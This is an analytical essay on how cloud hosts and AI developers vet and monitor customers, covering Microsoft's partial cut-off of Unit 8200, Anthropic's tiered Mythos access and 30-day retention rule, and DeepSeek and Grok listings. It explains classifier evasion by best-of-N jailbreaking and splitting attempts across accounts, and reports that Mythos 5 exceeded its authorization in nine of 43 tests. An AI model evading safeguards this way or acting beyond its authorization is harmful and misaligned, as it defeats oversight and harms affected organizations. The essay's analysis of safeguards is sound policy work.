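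On August 6, 2025, the Guardian published a joint investigation with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reporting that the Israeli military intelligence unit, Unit 8200, had used Azure since 2022 to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) reports that, according to intelligence sources, the unit turned to Microsoft because its own systems could not hold a whole population's calls. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands reportedly held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data. Microsoft told the Guardian that it had "no information" about the kind of data the military planned to store (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *Media response*).

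Nine days after the Guardian's article, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review, with technical help from an independent consulting firm. In September, before the review had finished, Microsoft told Israeli officials that Unit 8200 had violated its terms of service by storing the surveillance data in Azure, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*. It announced a partial cut-off on September 25, 50 days after the article and about three years after the reported start of the program.

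Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025). He wrote that Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that the company had applied this principle in every country for more than two decades. In May, Microsoft had also cited its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct, which require human oversight and access controls and forbid uses that inflict harm or affect people in unlawful ways. Neither Smith's message nor the August announcement identifies which clause prohibits mass surveillance.

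Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, including some storage and AI services. Smith did not say how many it had disabled or what the unit had used the AI services for. The ministry remained a customer, and Amnesty International pointed out that Microsoft still supplied it with other products, including some for security and military purposes. Smith assured employees that Microsoft would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

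The effect on Unit 8200 was probably small. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* reported the Guardian's finding that the unit had kept up to 8,000 terabytes of data in a Dutch data center and quickly moved it after the August article. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to Amazon Web Services, but neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the newspaper's questions about this, CBS News reported. Unnamed military officials told Israeli outlets that they had backed up the data in time and that the cut-off had not harmed the military's operations. These officials had a reason to play down the loss, but seven weeks is ample time to copy files. If the data did go to Amazon, Microsoft's decision changed which American company stored the recordings but did not stop the surveillance.

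The cut-off may have had an unintended effect on a US prosecution. In October 2026, The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* described reports that Microsoft's restrictions were complicating the case against a man accused of joining the Hamas-led attack of October 7, 2023. He had asked the court to stop authenticating six recordings that prosecutors were using as evidence. The reports are thin evidence, but they suggest that copying data elsewhere may not preserve everything a court needs.

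### How much a host can see

Microsoft's own systems detected the stolen keys, while journalists and their sources uncovered the stored phone calls. This is mainly because the cases involved different kinds of service, which Microsoft monitors differently.

A company that runs a model can detect misuse relatively easily. On Azure OpenAI, classifiers (programs that sort text and images into categories) check prompts and answers for harmful content. Other software looks for suspicious patterns in a customer's use, such as how often the customer triggers the classifiers and how severe the flagged content is. At the time of the lawsuit, Microsoft stored prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, and authorized employees could read only those its systems had flagged.

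Even on Azure OpenAI, customers with confidential or legally regulated data could apply to have abuse monitoring turned off if their use carried little risk of harm. Microsoft stored no prompts from the customers it exempted. The exemption is reasonable for a hospital, for example, but it means that Microsoft relies on what these customers say about themselves when they apply. Smith did not say whether the defense ministry had an exemption.

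With ordinary file storage, Microsoft sees much less. Smith wrote that the company does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation and had not looked at the ministry's. The second review relied on Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. These contained evidence about the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services, which supported "elements" of the Guardian's report. Such records can show that a customer is storing an enormous amount of data, but not that the data consists of phone calls. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not get itself because of its privacy commitments.

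Microsoft cannot see what customers do when they run its software on their own machines or use another company's cloud. It acknowledged in May that its first review covered neither case.

Privacy explains only part of the first review's failure. The storage records that supported the Guardian's account in September were Microsoft's own, and it could presumably have examined them in the spring without opening any files. The August article seems to have helped the reviewers by identifying the unit, country and kind of data to look for. Microsoft described the new allegations as more precise. Its staff may also have known more than the first reviewers learned from them, since the Guardian reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met Unit 8200's commander.

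Hosts could detect more violations by searching customers' files, but in most cases the harm would outweigh the benefit. Banks, hospitals and governments rent storage on the understanding that the host won't look at their files, and a company that did so whenever a newspaper made an accusation would lose their trust. Without such searches, enforcement depends on leaks, so a customer whose staff don't talk to journalists could run the same program for years.

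The ministry's case is only indirect evidence about model platforms, because the reported breach mainly concerned storage. It is more relevant to customers who combine storage with models, for example by storing recordings in one service and using a model to transcribe or search them. The model's operator might see millions of harmless-looking transcription requests and be unable to tell that the people on the recordings had never agreed to be recorded.

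### Who should judge a breach

Microsoft's remedies were narrow in both cases. It revoked individual keys without shutting down Azure OpenAI, and it disabled particular subscriptions without dropping the defense ministry as a customer. But the suspects and the ministry had very different protections against a mistake.

In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft could revoke the stolen keys on its own, but it needed a judge's permission to seize the website. The defendants could contest the claims once the court unsealed the case, although this may not be realistic for those living in Iran or Vietnam. Microsoft also had a commercial reason to act, because the group was using its service without paying and attaching Microsoft's name to abusive images.

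An ordinary Azure OpenAI customer suspected of misuse has less protection. According to the amended complaint, Microsoft emails the customer after a human reviewer confirms the abuse, and typically gives the customer a chance to explain or fix the problem. Continued abuse can lead to suspension or permanent loss of access, and in severe or repeated cases Microsoft may not offer the chance to explain. This is better than an unexplained ban, but Microsoft writes the rules, investigates the breach and decides the penalty, and the procedure includes no appeal to anyone outside the company.

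Microsoft gave the defense ministry special attention. Smith said the company had reviewed the decision with the ministry, and executives had informed Israeli officials before the public announcement. But Smith described no independent appeal, and the outside law firm, Covington & Burling, was working for Microsoft. A government ministry can also hire lawyers and call Microsoft's executives, which a small business often cannot do.

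Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, sets out the case against leaving such decisions to companies. A security agency that keeps sensitive data on a private company's servers could suddenly lose access to it, which could harm the public the agency protects. If companies cut off access often, governments would stop relying on them, especially foreign ones. It is also unclear how much service a company should withdraw. If Microsoft objects to surveillance itself, and not just to the use of its cloud for it, it is hard to say why the unit should keep Word, Excel or Windows. Berger suggests that US lawmakers consider whether the federal government should have a say in these decisions.

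Berger still leaves room for companies to intervene. After the failures of October 7, Unit 8200 had strong reasons to expand its surveillance, and courts in many democracies defer to governments on national security, so a company that can withdraw its servers may be one of the few outside checks that work. Berger asks companies to publish clear policies in advance and to be extremely careful before cutting off an agency that depends on them.

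Smith told employees, "We are a company," and said that every company decides what to sell. In May, Microsoft had described its relationship with the ministry as a standard commercial one, under the same terms as every other customer's. On this view, Microsoft was not acting as a regulator, because the ministry accepted published rules, broke them and lost some services, and a customer that doesn't want such conditions can buy its own servers.

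This reply is convincing about Microsoft's right to stop providing a service. Governments often sign contracts with conditions, and a state has more power than most customers to negotiate different ones. A military that agreed to a ban on mass surveillance would have little reason to complain if its supplier enforced it.

The reply is less convincing on whether Microsoft judged the facts correctly. It is not obvious what counts as "mass surveillance", and an intelligence agency would argue that intercepting calls in a hostile territory is its lawful job. Microsoft applied the term without reading the data, four months after it had found no breach. It may well have been right, since its records supported parts of a detailed press investigation. But customers can't tell from a published rule how the company will interpret it, and the ministry had no neutral body to ask. The same question arose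 in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over Anthropic's terms of use.

The Palestinians whose calls the unit reportedly recorded had even less say. They had no contract with Microsoft, and Microsoft's decision to look again depended on journalists finding sources willing to talk. In the Storm-2139 case, Microsoft at least told known victims about the images and the lawsuit.

In June 2026, after the outside review ended, Microsoft tightened its human rights rules and its supervision of defense contracts, according to *בשל סערת המעקב של צה"ל* (פיאלקוב, 2026). The changes apply to security agencies worldwide and include stricter checks on these customers and new channels for employees to report concerns, as *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200* (אדלסון, 2026) describes. The stricter checks are a sensible response to the privacy problem, because Microsoft can ask an agency what it plans to store without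 reading its files. The reporting channels could reveal problems before a newspaper does, although the reports will still go to the company that profits from the contract.

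## Who may use Claude Mythos, and who checks

Claude Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the best human experts. Anthropic tried to judge customers before they could send the model a prompt, whereas Microsoft judged its customers after evidence of harm emerged. Anthropic first invited a short list of companies and now takes applications, including from freelancers.

### From 12 companies to about 200

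On April 7, 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before attackers found the flaws. In a draft blog post it accidentally made public in March, Anthropic had warned of models that could "exploit vulnerabilities in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders", as Fortune (2026) reported. By the launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers.

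*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the 12 launch partners as US technology and financial companies whose systems control critical infrastructure. The three hosts, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, were all partners, according to Reuters' *Anthropic touts AI cybersecurity project with Big Tech partners* (2026), so they were also among the first customers.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos | Who chose them |
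|---|---|---|
| April 7 | 12 US companies | Anthropic |
| After the launch | About 40 more US software companies | Anthropic, in consultation with US security agencies |
| Early June | About 150 more organizations in 15 countries | Anthropic, with government approval for some |
| June 26 | More than 100 US organizations, after a two-week halt | The Commerce Department |
| From October 6 | Organizations and individuals that pass verification | Anthropic, with the government for the highest tier |

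The June expansion caused trouble. Anthropic gave the administration a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, which it approved. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. That makes about 161 organizations, probably much the same group as the 150 newcomers Anthropic announced on June 2 (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups*, 2026).

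White House officials complained that Anthropic did not at first name the additions, according to *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026). There seems to have been no agreed procedure for adding names, so Anthropic could think it only had to notify the government, while officials could think they had approved a closed list.

Officials suspected that one addition, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. According to *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* in Tom's Hardware, Wired identified the company as SK Telecom, the country's largest wireless carrier. The White House told Anthropic to cut the company off, and Anthropic quickly did. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan in mid-June that the request had come several weeks earlier, but other accounts put the cutoff only days before June 12.

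SK Telecom replied that there was "no basis" for linking it with China. The public evidence against it is thin. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials and triggered Anthropic crisis* reports that SK Telecom's parent, SK Group, has large business interests in China and held a stake in the state-owned carrier China Unicom until 2009. Neither fact would put SK Telecom over the 50 percent threshold in Anthropic's ownership rule. SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, according to AI News (2026), so Anthropic was vetting one of its own shareholders.

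Intelligence agencies may know things about a foreign carrier that Anthropic can't find out, which is a good reason to consult them. But a company in SK Telecom's position can't answer evidence it hasn't seen. The dispute also damaged officials' trust in Anthropic and contributed to the export-control order of June 12, after which Anthropic took its newest models offline.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners", according to a letter described in CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. Foreign members of Glasswing had to wait. Anthropic had consulted the government about its first customers, but by the end of June it needed the government's permission to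 give customers access.

### One model sold as two products

On June 9, three days before the order, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved customers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that both use the same underlying model. They differ in their safeguards, especially the classifiers that block requests or answers that look dangerous.

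When a classifier blocked a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. AWS told Bedrock customers that this applied to harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and health, and that they would pay only the lower Opus price for rerouted requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention, And Vendor Risk* reports that Anthropic said rerouting happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

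Anthropic deliberately set these classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. They may block an analyst who asks Fable to take apart a virus found on a company laptop, because an attacker might ask for the same thing. Mythos is meant for people like this analyst. At launch, AWS (2026) described Mythos 5 as "the same model without those safety classifiers", while Anthropic says it has fewer safeguards.

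This design lets Anthropic sell the model's other abilities to everyone without training a weaker version. But Fable customers are still using a model with dangerous abilities, and only the safeguards keep those abilities out of reach. An attacker can try to trick the classifiers or steal an approved Mythos customer's login. Customer vetting does little against stolen credentials, such as the businesses' Azure keys that Storm-2139 obtained.

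### What an applicant has to show

Anthropic already ran a Cyber Verification Program, which relaxed the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for security professionals. The program's early checks could be quick. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) described being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved in the afternoon.

In August, Anthropic gave customers on its Enterprise plans limited access to Mythos 5 through a tool that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). On October 6, it added Mythos itself to its Cyber Verification Program and divided access into three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

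| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Authorized test attacks on power grids, flight systems or interbank transfers |
| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Users allowed | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
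| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |
| Reviewer | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic with the US government |

Mythos users' permissions now depend on their access tier. Each tier relaxes the cybersecurity safeguards to a different degree, but none changes the biology safeguards. Anthropic forbids some activities at every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data.

Companies pay some small firms to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out what such a firm would need for Red Team Access. An administrator gives the firm's legal name, address and registration number and proves their own identity. The firm can then show a recognized accreditation or public credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. If it has neither, it can show that it has existed for at least a year, employs two certified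 testers and has done recent work (shown, for example, by a redacted report).

The firm must also attest that it uses phishing-resistant logins, controls its staff's devices and runs background checks. It needs separate approval to use Mythos for clients, which Anthropic currently allows in two arrangements. In one, the firm's own staff operate the model and clients get only the finished report. In the other, clients use a defensive product that doesn't let them direct the model or see its raw answers.

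Individuals need to provide much less. A freelance bug hunter with a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access with a government photo ID, a description of the work, and possibly a live selfie. Six months after restricting Mythos to 12 companies, Anthropic was offering a more restricted version to people it had vetted mainly by checking their ID. This is a large change, although the tier's remaining safeguards still block offensive work.

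Anthropic checks identity most strictly. It asks for evidence it can confirm independently, such as a public registry, and usually rejects a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile. It largely relies on applicants' own statements about their security controls, though its software enforces some of the rules. For example, if a customer exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces in Anthropic's developer console lose the special access until it is back under the limit.

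An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also listed reasons for turning an organization down. One is the risk that a government could compel the organization to share its access, which is also the concern behind the ownership rule. Anthropic is also more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These criteria are sensible but vague. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days, but may struggle to tell which criterion it failed. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

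OpenAI has a similar system called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to AppSec Santa, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on April 30, 2026, after criticizing Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argued that the two companies had gained power over which defenders get the best tools. This concern was strongest when Glasswing was invitation-only, because its launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose competitors had to wait. Published criteria reduce the problem, but the developer still judges applications.

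### Who decides when a cloud sells the model

Anthropic decides who may use Claude Mythos through Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Customers have to create an Anthropic account, link it to their cloud account, and apply through Anthropic's portal. To link an AWS account, an administrator creates a special role inside it, which proves that the applicant controls the account. Google and Microsoft customers prove this by running commands. Mythos becomes available through the cloud about five business days after Anthropic approves the application.

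The cloud host supplies the account, billing and sometimes the servers, but has no stated role in approving applicants. This arrangement removes one weakness of selling through Bedrock, where Anthropic otherwise learns little about its customers, but it does not guarantee that Anthropic can monitor what customers do once approved.

Anthropic runs the models in Microsoft Foundry, so it can monitor them itself. Google runs the servers on its Agent Platform, and customers in the program must switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

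Bedrock is the exception because, according to Anthropic, it doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety warnings that the program normally requires. Anthropic therefore admits only Bedrock customers that already have an exemption from its data storage rules. Oddly, this means that nobody has to keep the prompts of the Bedrock customers with the most powerful cyber tools.

AWS, however, says its own staff review flagged traffic from the Fable models. The two descriptions are compatible if the program requires review by Anthropic's employees, or if one of the documents is out of date.

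### The 30-day rule

Approving a customer does little to predict how its employees, or someone who steals their passwords, will later use the model. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore began requiring that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days, even for business customers who had previously arranged for nothing to be stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only when software can compare many requests.

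One of Anthropic's examples is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If a classifier has an independent 99 percent chance of stopping each version, an attacker who tries 300 has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Someone who saw only the successful request might take it for an oddly worded question about network software, but someone with the full log would also see the hundreds of refusals around it.

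A simple counter could catch this attacker without storing any text, because 300 refusals on one account are suspicious on their own. But the attacker could spread the attempts over 30 accounts, so that each had only about 10 refusals, and connecting them would require comparing their wording. Other attackers might never trigger a classifier. One could ask on Monday which machines on a network run outdated software, on Wednesday how to test a known flaw, and on Friday how to copy large numbers of files. A system administrator might ask all three questions for good reasons, and only the sequence, together with other signs such as an unfamiliar login, would suggest data theft.

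The rule also has limits, because an attacker can work for longer than 30 days or use several clouds, each of which would hold only part of the evidence.

Anthropic says that its employees cannot read stored conversations by default. Where Anthropic holds the data, a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation for reasons such as an automated warning. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

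The rule initially removed one of Bedrock's main selling points, that customers' data stayed within AWS. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), this had been true for every earlier model on Bedrock, but customers could use Fable 5 only after turning on a setting called "provider_data_share". The setting let Amazon send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, and AWS warned them that their data "will leave AWS's data and security boundary".

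### Customers' objections

Security analysts at Securosis wrote that Amazon had given up its neutrality: "The broker is now a passthrough." Companies had chosen Bedrock partly to avoid trusting each model's developer with their data, but now they had to trust Anthropic with it to get the best model. Forrester noted that the rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic stored nothing.

In lebovic's discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, one commenter pointed out that a programming assistant may send the model a company's entire codebase, and that Anthropic promised deletion after 30 days only in "almost all" cases. According to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026), the day after Microsoft began selling Fable 5, it told its employees not to use the model for work. Mentat is a weak source, but a cloud host would have the same reasons as other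 companies to protect its code.

For banks, law firms and hospitals, adding another company that holds their data can mean notifying every client and rewriting contracts. Laws and professional rules may also bar even a careful reviewer at Anthropic from reading privileged legal documents or reports on a drug's side effects.

The companies then backed down in stages. Amazon now keeps the text and does any human review itself, and AWS calls the old sharing setting "legacy". It is unclear how much text, if any, reached Anthropic before the change. Customers who left the old setting on do not need to change it, although it permits sharing that Amazon no longer does.

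In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a further concession that Anthropic had worked out with more than 100 customers and the three cloud companies. Under this system, a company can keep the 30-day record in its own cloud storage, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's software scans the record and sends any warning to the company's security staff, and Anthropic's employees do not have to see it. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with no stored record. On Bedrock, this arrangement runs through December 31, 2026.

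The new system should work well against stolen passwords and rogue employees, because the company receiving the warning is the victim and wants to act. It works less well when the company itself is the culprit. Anthropic partly deals with this by choosing which customers are eligible, and its real-time classifiers still apply to them. An attack spread over several customers may also become harder to spot when each customer holds its own record.

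OpenAI introduced a similar policy on customer-controlled storage in August, according to The Stack. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier has flagged. This protects customers' privacy better than storing everything, but it would miss an attacker whose questions each looked ordinary.

### Government clouds and customers' own buildings

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to verified US public-sector security teams through Bedrock in AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for government work. US citizens operate GovCloud, and approved customers can use Mythos there on material covered by US arms-export rules, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026).

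The benefits for defenders can be large. Some participants in the earlier limited program found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. One analyst at the contractor Booz Allen used Mythos Preview to review eight live systems in 12 days. The company said this would otherwise have taken a larger team several months.

Agencies in GovCloud still have to pass Anthropic's verification to get access. But if the general restriction on Bedrock also applies there, the approved agencies are using Mythos under an exemption from storage. They have legitimate reasons for secrecy, and an agency that monitors its own staff well may not need Anthropic's help. However, an outsider would have little chance of noticing if an agency failed to monitor its staff well.

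Vetting customers also doesn't stop a model from exceeding its instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 went beyond what it was authorized to do in nine of the 43 experiments the institute ran on the model's cyber abilities, affecting real people and organizations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic网安模型首次进入美政府云，早期计划发现至少12.9万个漏洞* (2026). A trustworthy customer can unintentionally cause harm this way, so someone has to monitor what the model does even after the customer has been vetted.

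Two days after the GovCloud announcement, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories* (2026) introduced a way to run Claude in customers' data centers. The customer provides the building and electricity, and AWS installs and operates the machines. The service is for customers that must keep certain data on their premises under the law or their internal rules. Interested organizations include the Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras.

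Anthropic can't see customers' prompts or Claude's answers on Amazon Bedrock. Amazon also advertises "Zero Operator Access", meaning that the staff who run its machines have no technical way to read what customers process on them. Automated checks can still work, because software can block a request without showing it to anyone, and AWS reserves the right to use such checks on Bedrock generally. AWS should also be able to measure how heavily a customer uses the model and to stop the service. But people outside the customer's organization largely lose the ability to read a suspicious conversation and decide whether it was an attack.

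Anthropic's storage rule is supposed to cover its strongest models on every platform. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists each version of Fable and Mythos and applies the same policy to all of them, subject to the exemptions. If a customer runs one of these models in its own data center, the 30-day record would most naturally be kept there too, with warnings going to the customer's own staff. That would suit a bank worried about stolen passwords. But Amazon also offers these installations to groups of government agencies, and if an agency misused the model, it might be the only one to receive the warning.

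## DeepSeek and Grok in the cloud catalogues

Delisting a dangerous model removes it for everyone, while vetting only limits who can use it, so a host needs a strong reason to delist. DeepSeek and xAI gave critics such reasons. Researchers found DeepSeek's R1 easy to misuse, and Microsoft suspected people linked to DeepSeek of extracting data from OpenAI. xAI let users of its own service make sexualized images of real people with its model, Grok.

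### R1 arrives during an investigation

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, China, released R1 on January 20, 2025. The model roughly matched OpenAI's best reasoning model on several mathematics and coding tests, and anyone could download it. *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* (Foley, 2025) reported that Microsoft had added R1 to its catalogues within days. Amazon let customers run R1 through Bedrock from January 30, and in March it added a version that it managed itself.

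On January 29, the day Microsoft announced the listing, news broke that Microsoft and OpenAI were investigating whether a group linked to DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI data without authorization. According to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025), Microsoft's security researchers had noticed the previous fall that people who might be linked to DeepSeek were extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

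Microsoft was therefore selling a model while investigating whether its maker had taken data from OpenAI, a company in which Microsoft had invested. These actions conflict less than they seem to, because the investigation was unfinished and the unnamed sources described only a possible link. R1's license also let anyone run or sell the model without paying DeepSeek, so a refusal by Microsoft would have cost DeepSeek little money and recovered no data. But other developers would have learned from a refusal that they could lose a place in the catalog by copying.

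### Bad test results and a warning to customers

Two days after the listing, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published a test of R1. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from a standard set and used software to find wordings that would get past the model's safeguards. R1 blocked none of them. OpenAI's o1-preview let through 26 percent, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which Microsoft and Amazon also sold, let through 96 percent. A host that delisted R1 for this result would have struggled to justify keeping Llama.

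The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested an updated version, R1-0528, in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models in the test. Agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks) were also about 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions if they ran on DeepSeek's model. This test is stronger evidence against DeepSeek because it compared the model with recent American ones. But both tests measured the model without the filters a host can add.

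In *DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry*, Microsoft told customers that R1 had been through "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations", meaning that testers had tried to make it misbehave, and that Azure would filter content by default. When it added R1-0528, Microsoft (2025) acknowledged that researchers had found the model weaker than others on safety and jailbreak tests, though no worse than the original R1. It suggested that customers use the filters, which they could turn off, and run their own evaluations.

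The warning was useful, but it left much of the safety decision to customers. A small software firm probably doesn't have staff who can test a model for weeks, though a bank may. Customers who are told that a model was tested also don't learn what result would have kept it out of the catalog.

### The case for choice and isolation

Microsoft has kept adding DeepSeek's models. On April 30, 2026, it introduced V4 Flash and announced that the larger V4 Pro would follow. Savage (2026) argued in *Introducing DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro in Microsoft Foundry* that no single model is best for every task, since some tasks need careful reasoning and others need speed or low cost. In July, FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, noted reports that Microsoft was considering a US-hosted DeepSeek as an alternative to its other AI products. By August, Foundry also listed a newer version of V4 Flash.

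Microsoft's other defense is that the model runs in isolation from DeepSeek. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* describes the model as "Secure and managed by Microsoft", with no dependence on third parties. DeepSeek supplied the model file, but customers' prompts go to Microsoft's servers and are answered without DeepSeek's involvement.

Microsoft sold DeepSeek's R1 model on Azure but restricted DeepSeek's app. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Brad Smith said that Microsoft did not let its employees use the app, or offer it in its own store, because of concerns about data reaching China and about propaganda. He also said that Microsoft had altered the model to remove harmful side effects, but did not give details. A month earlier, Microsoft had released MAI-DS-R1, a retrained version that answers questions the original avoids because of Chinese censorship. A host can fix an open-weight model this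 way itself, but usually has to ask the developer to fix a closed one.

Isolation addresses the data risk well, and even prominent critics of Chinese AI accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces it. But isolation doesn't change what a model learned in training, so a copy hosted in the United States can be as easy to jailbreak as one hosted in China.

Customers also have to check which version they are buying. Microsoft's *FW-DeepSeek-V4-Pro* offers the same model through Fireworks AI, an American company. With that version, customers' data leaves Microsoft's systems, and Foundry's commitments about where it processes data do not apply. The data still doesn't go to DeepSeek, but a customer who chose Foundry so that only Microsoft would handle its data could easily pick the wrong version.

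### Grok

On May 19, 2025, Microsoft added Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini, models from Elon Musk's company xAI, to its Azure platform and committed to hosting and billing for them itself. Days earlier, the Grok chatbot on Musk's social network X had inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the chatbot's standing instructions. Those instructions were part of xAI's own service, and Azure customers write their own, so the change would not have affected them.

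A much larger scandal followed in late December 2025, when X users started asking Grok to edit photographs of real women and girls to show them in bikinis or with even less clothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. In January, X limited image generation to paying subscribers, then announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

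US senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores until Musk's companies fixed the problem. App stores were a more obvious target than clouds because they distributed the product that made the images. Removing the apps would have stopped new installations and pressured Musk, although people could still have used the websites.

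The Grok 3 models that Microsoft had launched on Azure produced text, so withdrawing them would not have stopped the images. It would have punished xAI for its conduct elsewhere. Microsoft had some grounds for doing that, since it had sued Storm-2139 for using Azure to make similar images of celebrities. But Azure customers who used Grok 3 for unrelated work, such as sorting invoices, would have lost access to it too. These events don't establish whether Microsoft, or Oracle, which had also begun selling Grok in 2025, reconsidered its listings.

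DeepSeek raises the same issue, because the suspected extraction of OpenAI's data also took place outside the service Microsoft was selling. A host could reasonably refuse to do business with a developer that steals or causes serious harm. It would need a published standard, because without one it could drop small suppliers for conduct it tolerates in large ones.

### Removals elsewhere

Hosts routinely withdraw models for reasons unrelated to safety, such as when a newer version replaces an older one. Microsoft's *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731* describes that version as the official release, replacing a preview.

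Other kinds of platform have removed models over harm. In 2022 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, blocked access to GPT-4chan, which a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive message board and used to post there automatically. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models that imitate real people after pressure from payment companies. Users had saved copies of many of these models, and in July the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

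In November 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma, Google's open-weight model, had invented an accusation of rape against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, explaining that people other than developers had been using it there to ask factual questions. The removal limited who would see the fault, but developers could still use Gemma through Google's programming interface.

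Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024) why such decisions are difficult. Like a video, a model can contain objectionable material, but it is also an open-ended tool that may serve both a researcher and a harasser. A moderator can judge a video by watching it but can learn little from a model file until somebody runs it.

Gorwa and Veale use incidents at Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai to show how platforms respond, which includes attaching licenses that forbid certain uses, restricting access, screening uploads automatically, and developing policies in public. They consider these methods valuable but limited. They think such marketplaces could become a careful, fair and proportionate point of access for regulators if the platforms put more resources into this work.

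Hugging Face and Civitai accept uploads from large numbers of users, so they can't study each model closely. Microsoft can study DeepSeek's models more easily. It calls the models it sells directly a "select portfolio", so it chooses each of them, and it can test a model before launch and watch for signs of misuse afterward. It therefore has less excuse than an open marketplace for not saying when it would refuse a model. Gorwa and Veale's point about general-purpose tools still applies, because Microsoft can't learn from even thorough testing what each customer will do.

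### The House chairs' report

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says the models are following the same path as telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later set up a $5 billion program to replace that equipment.

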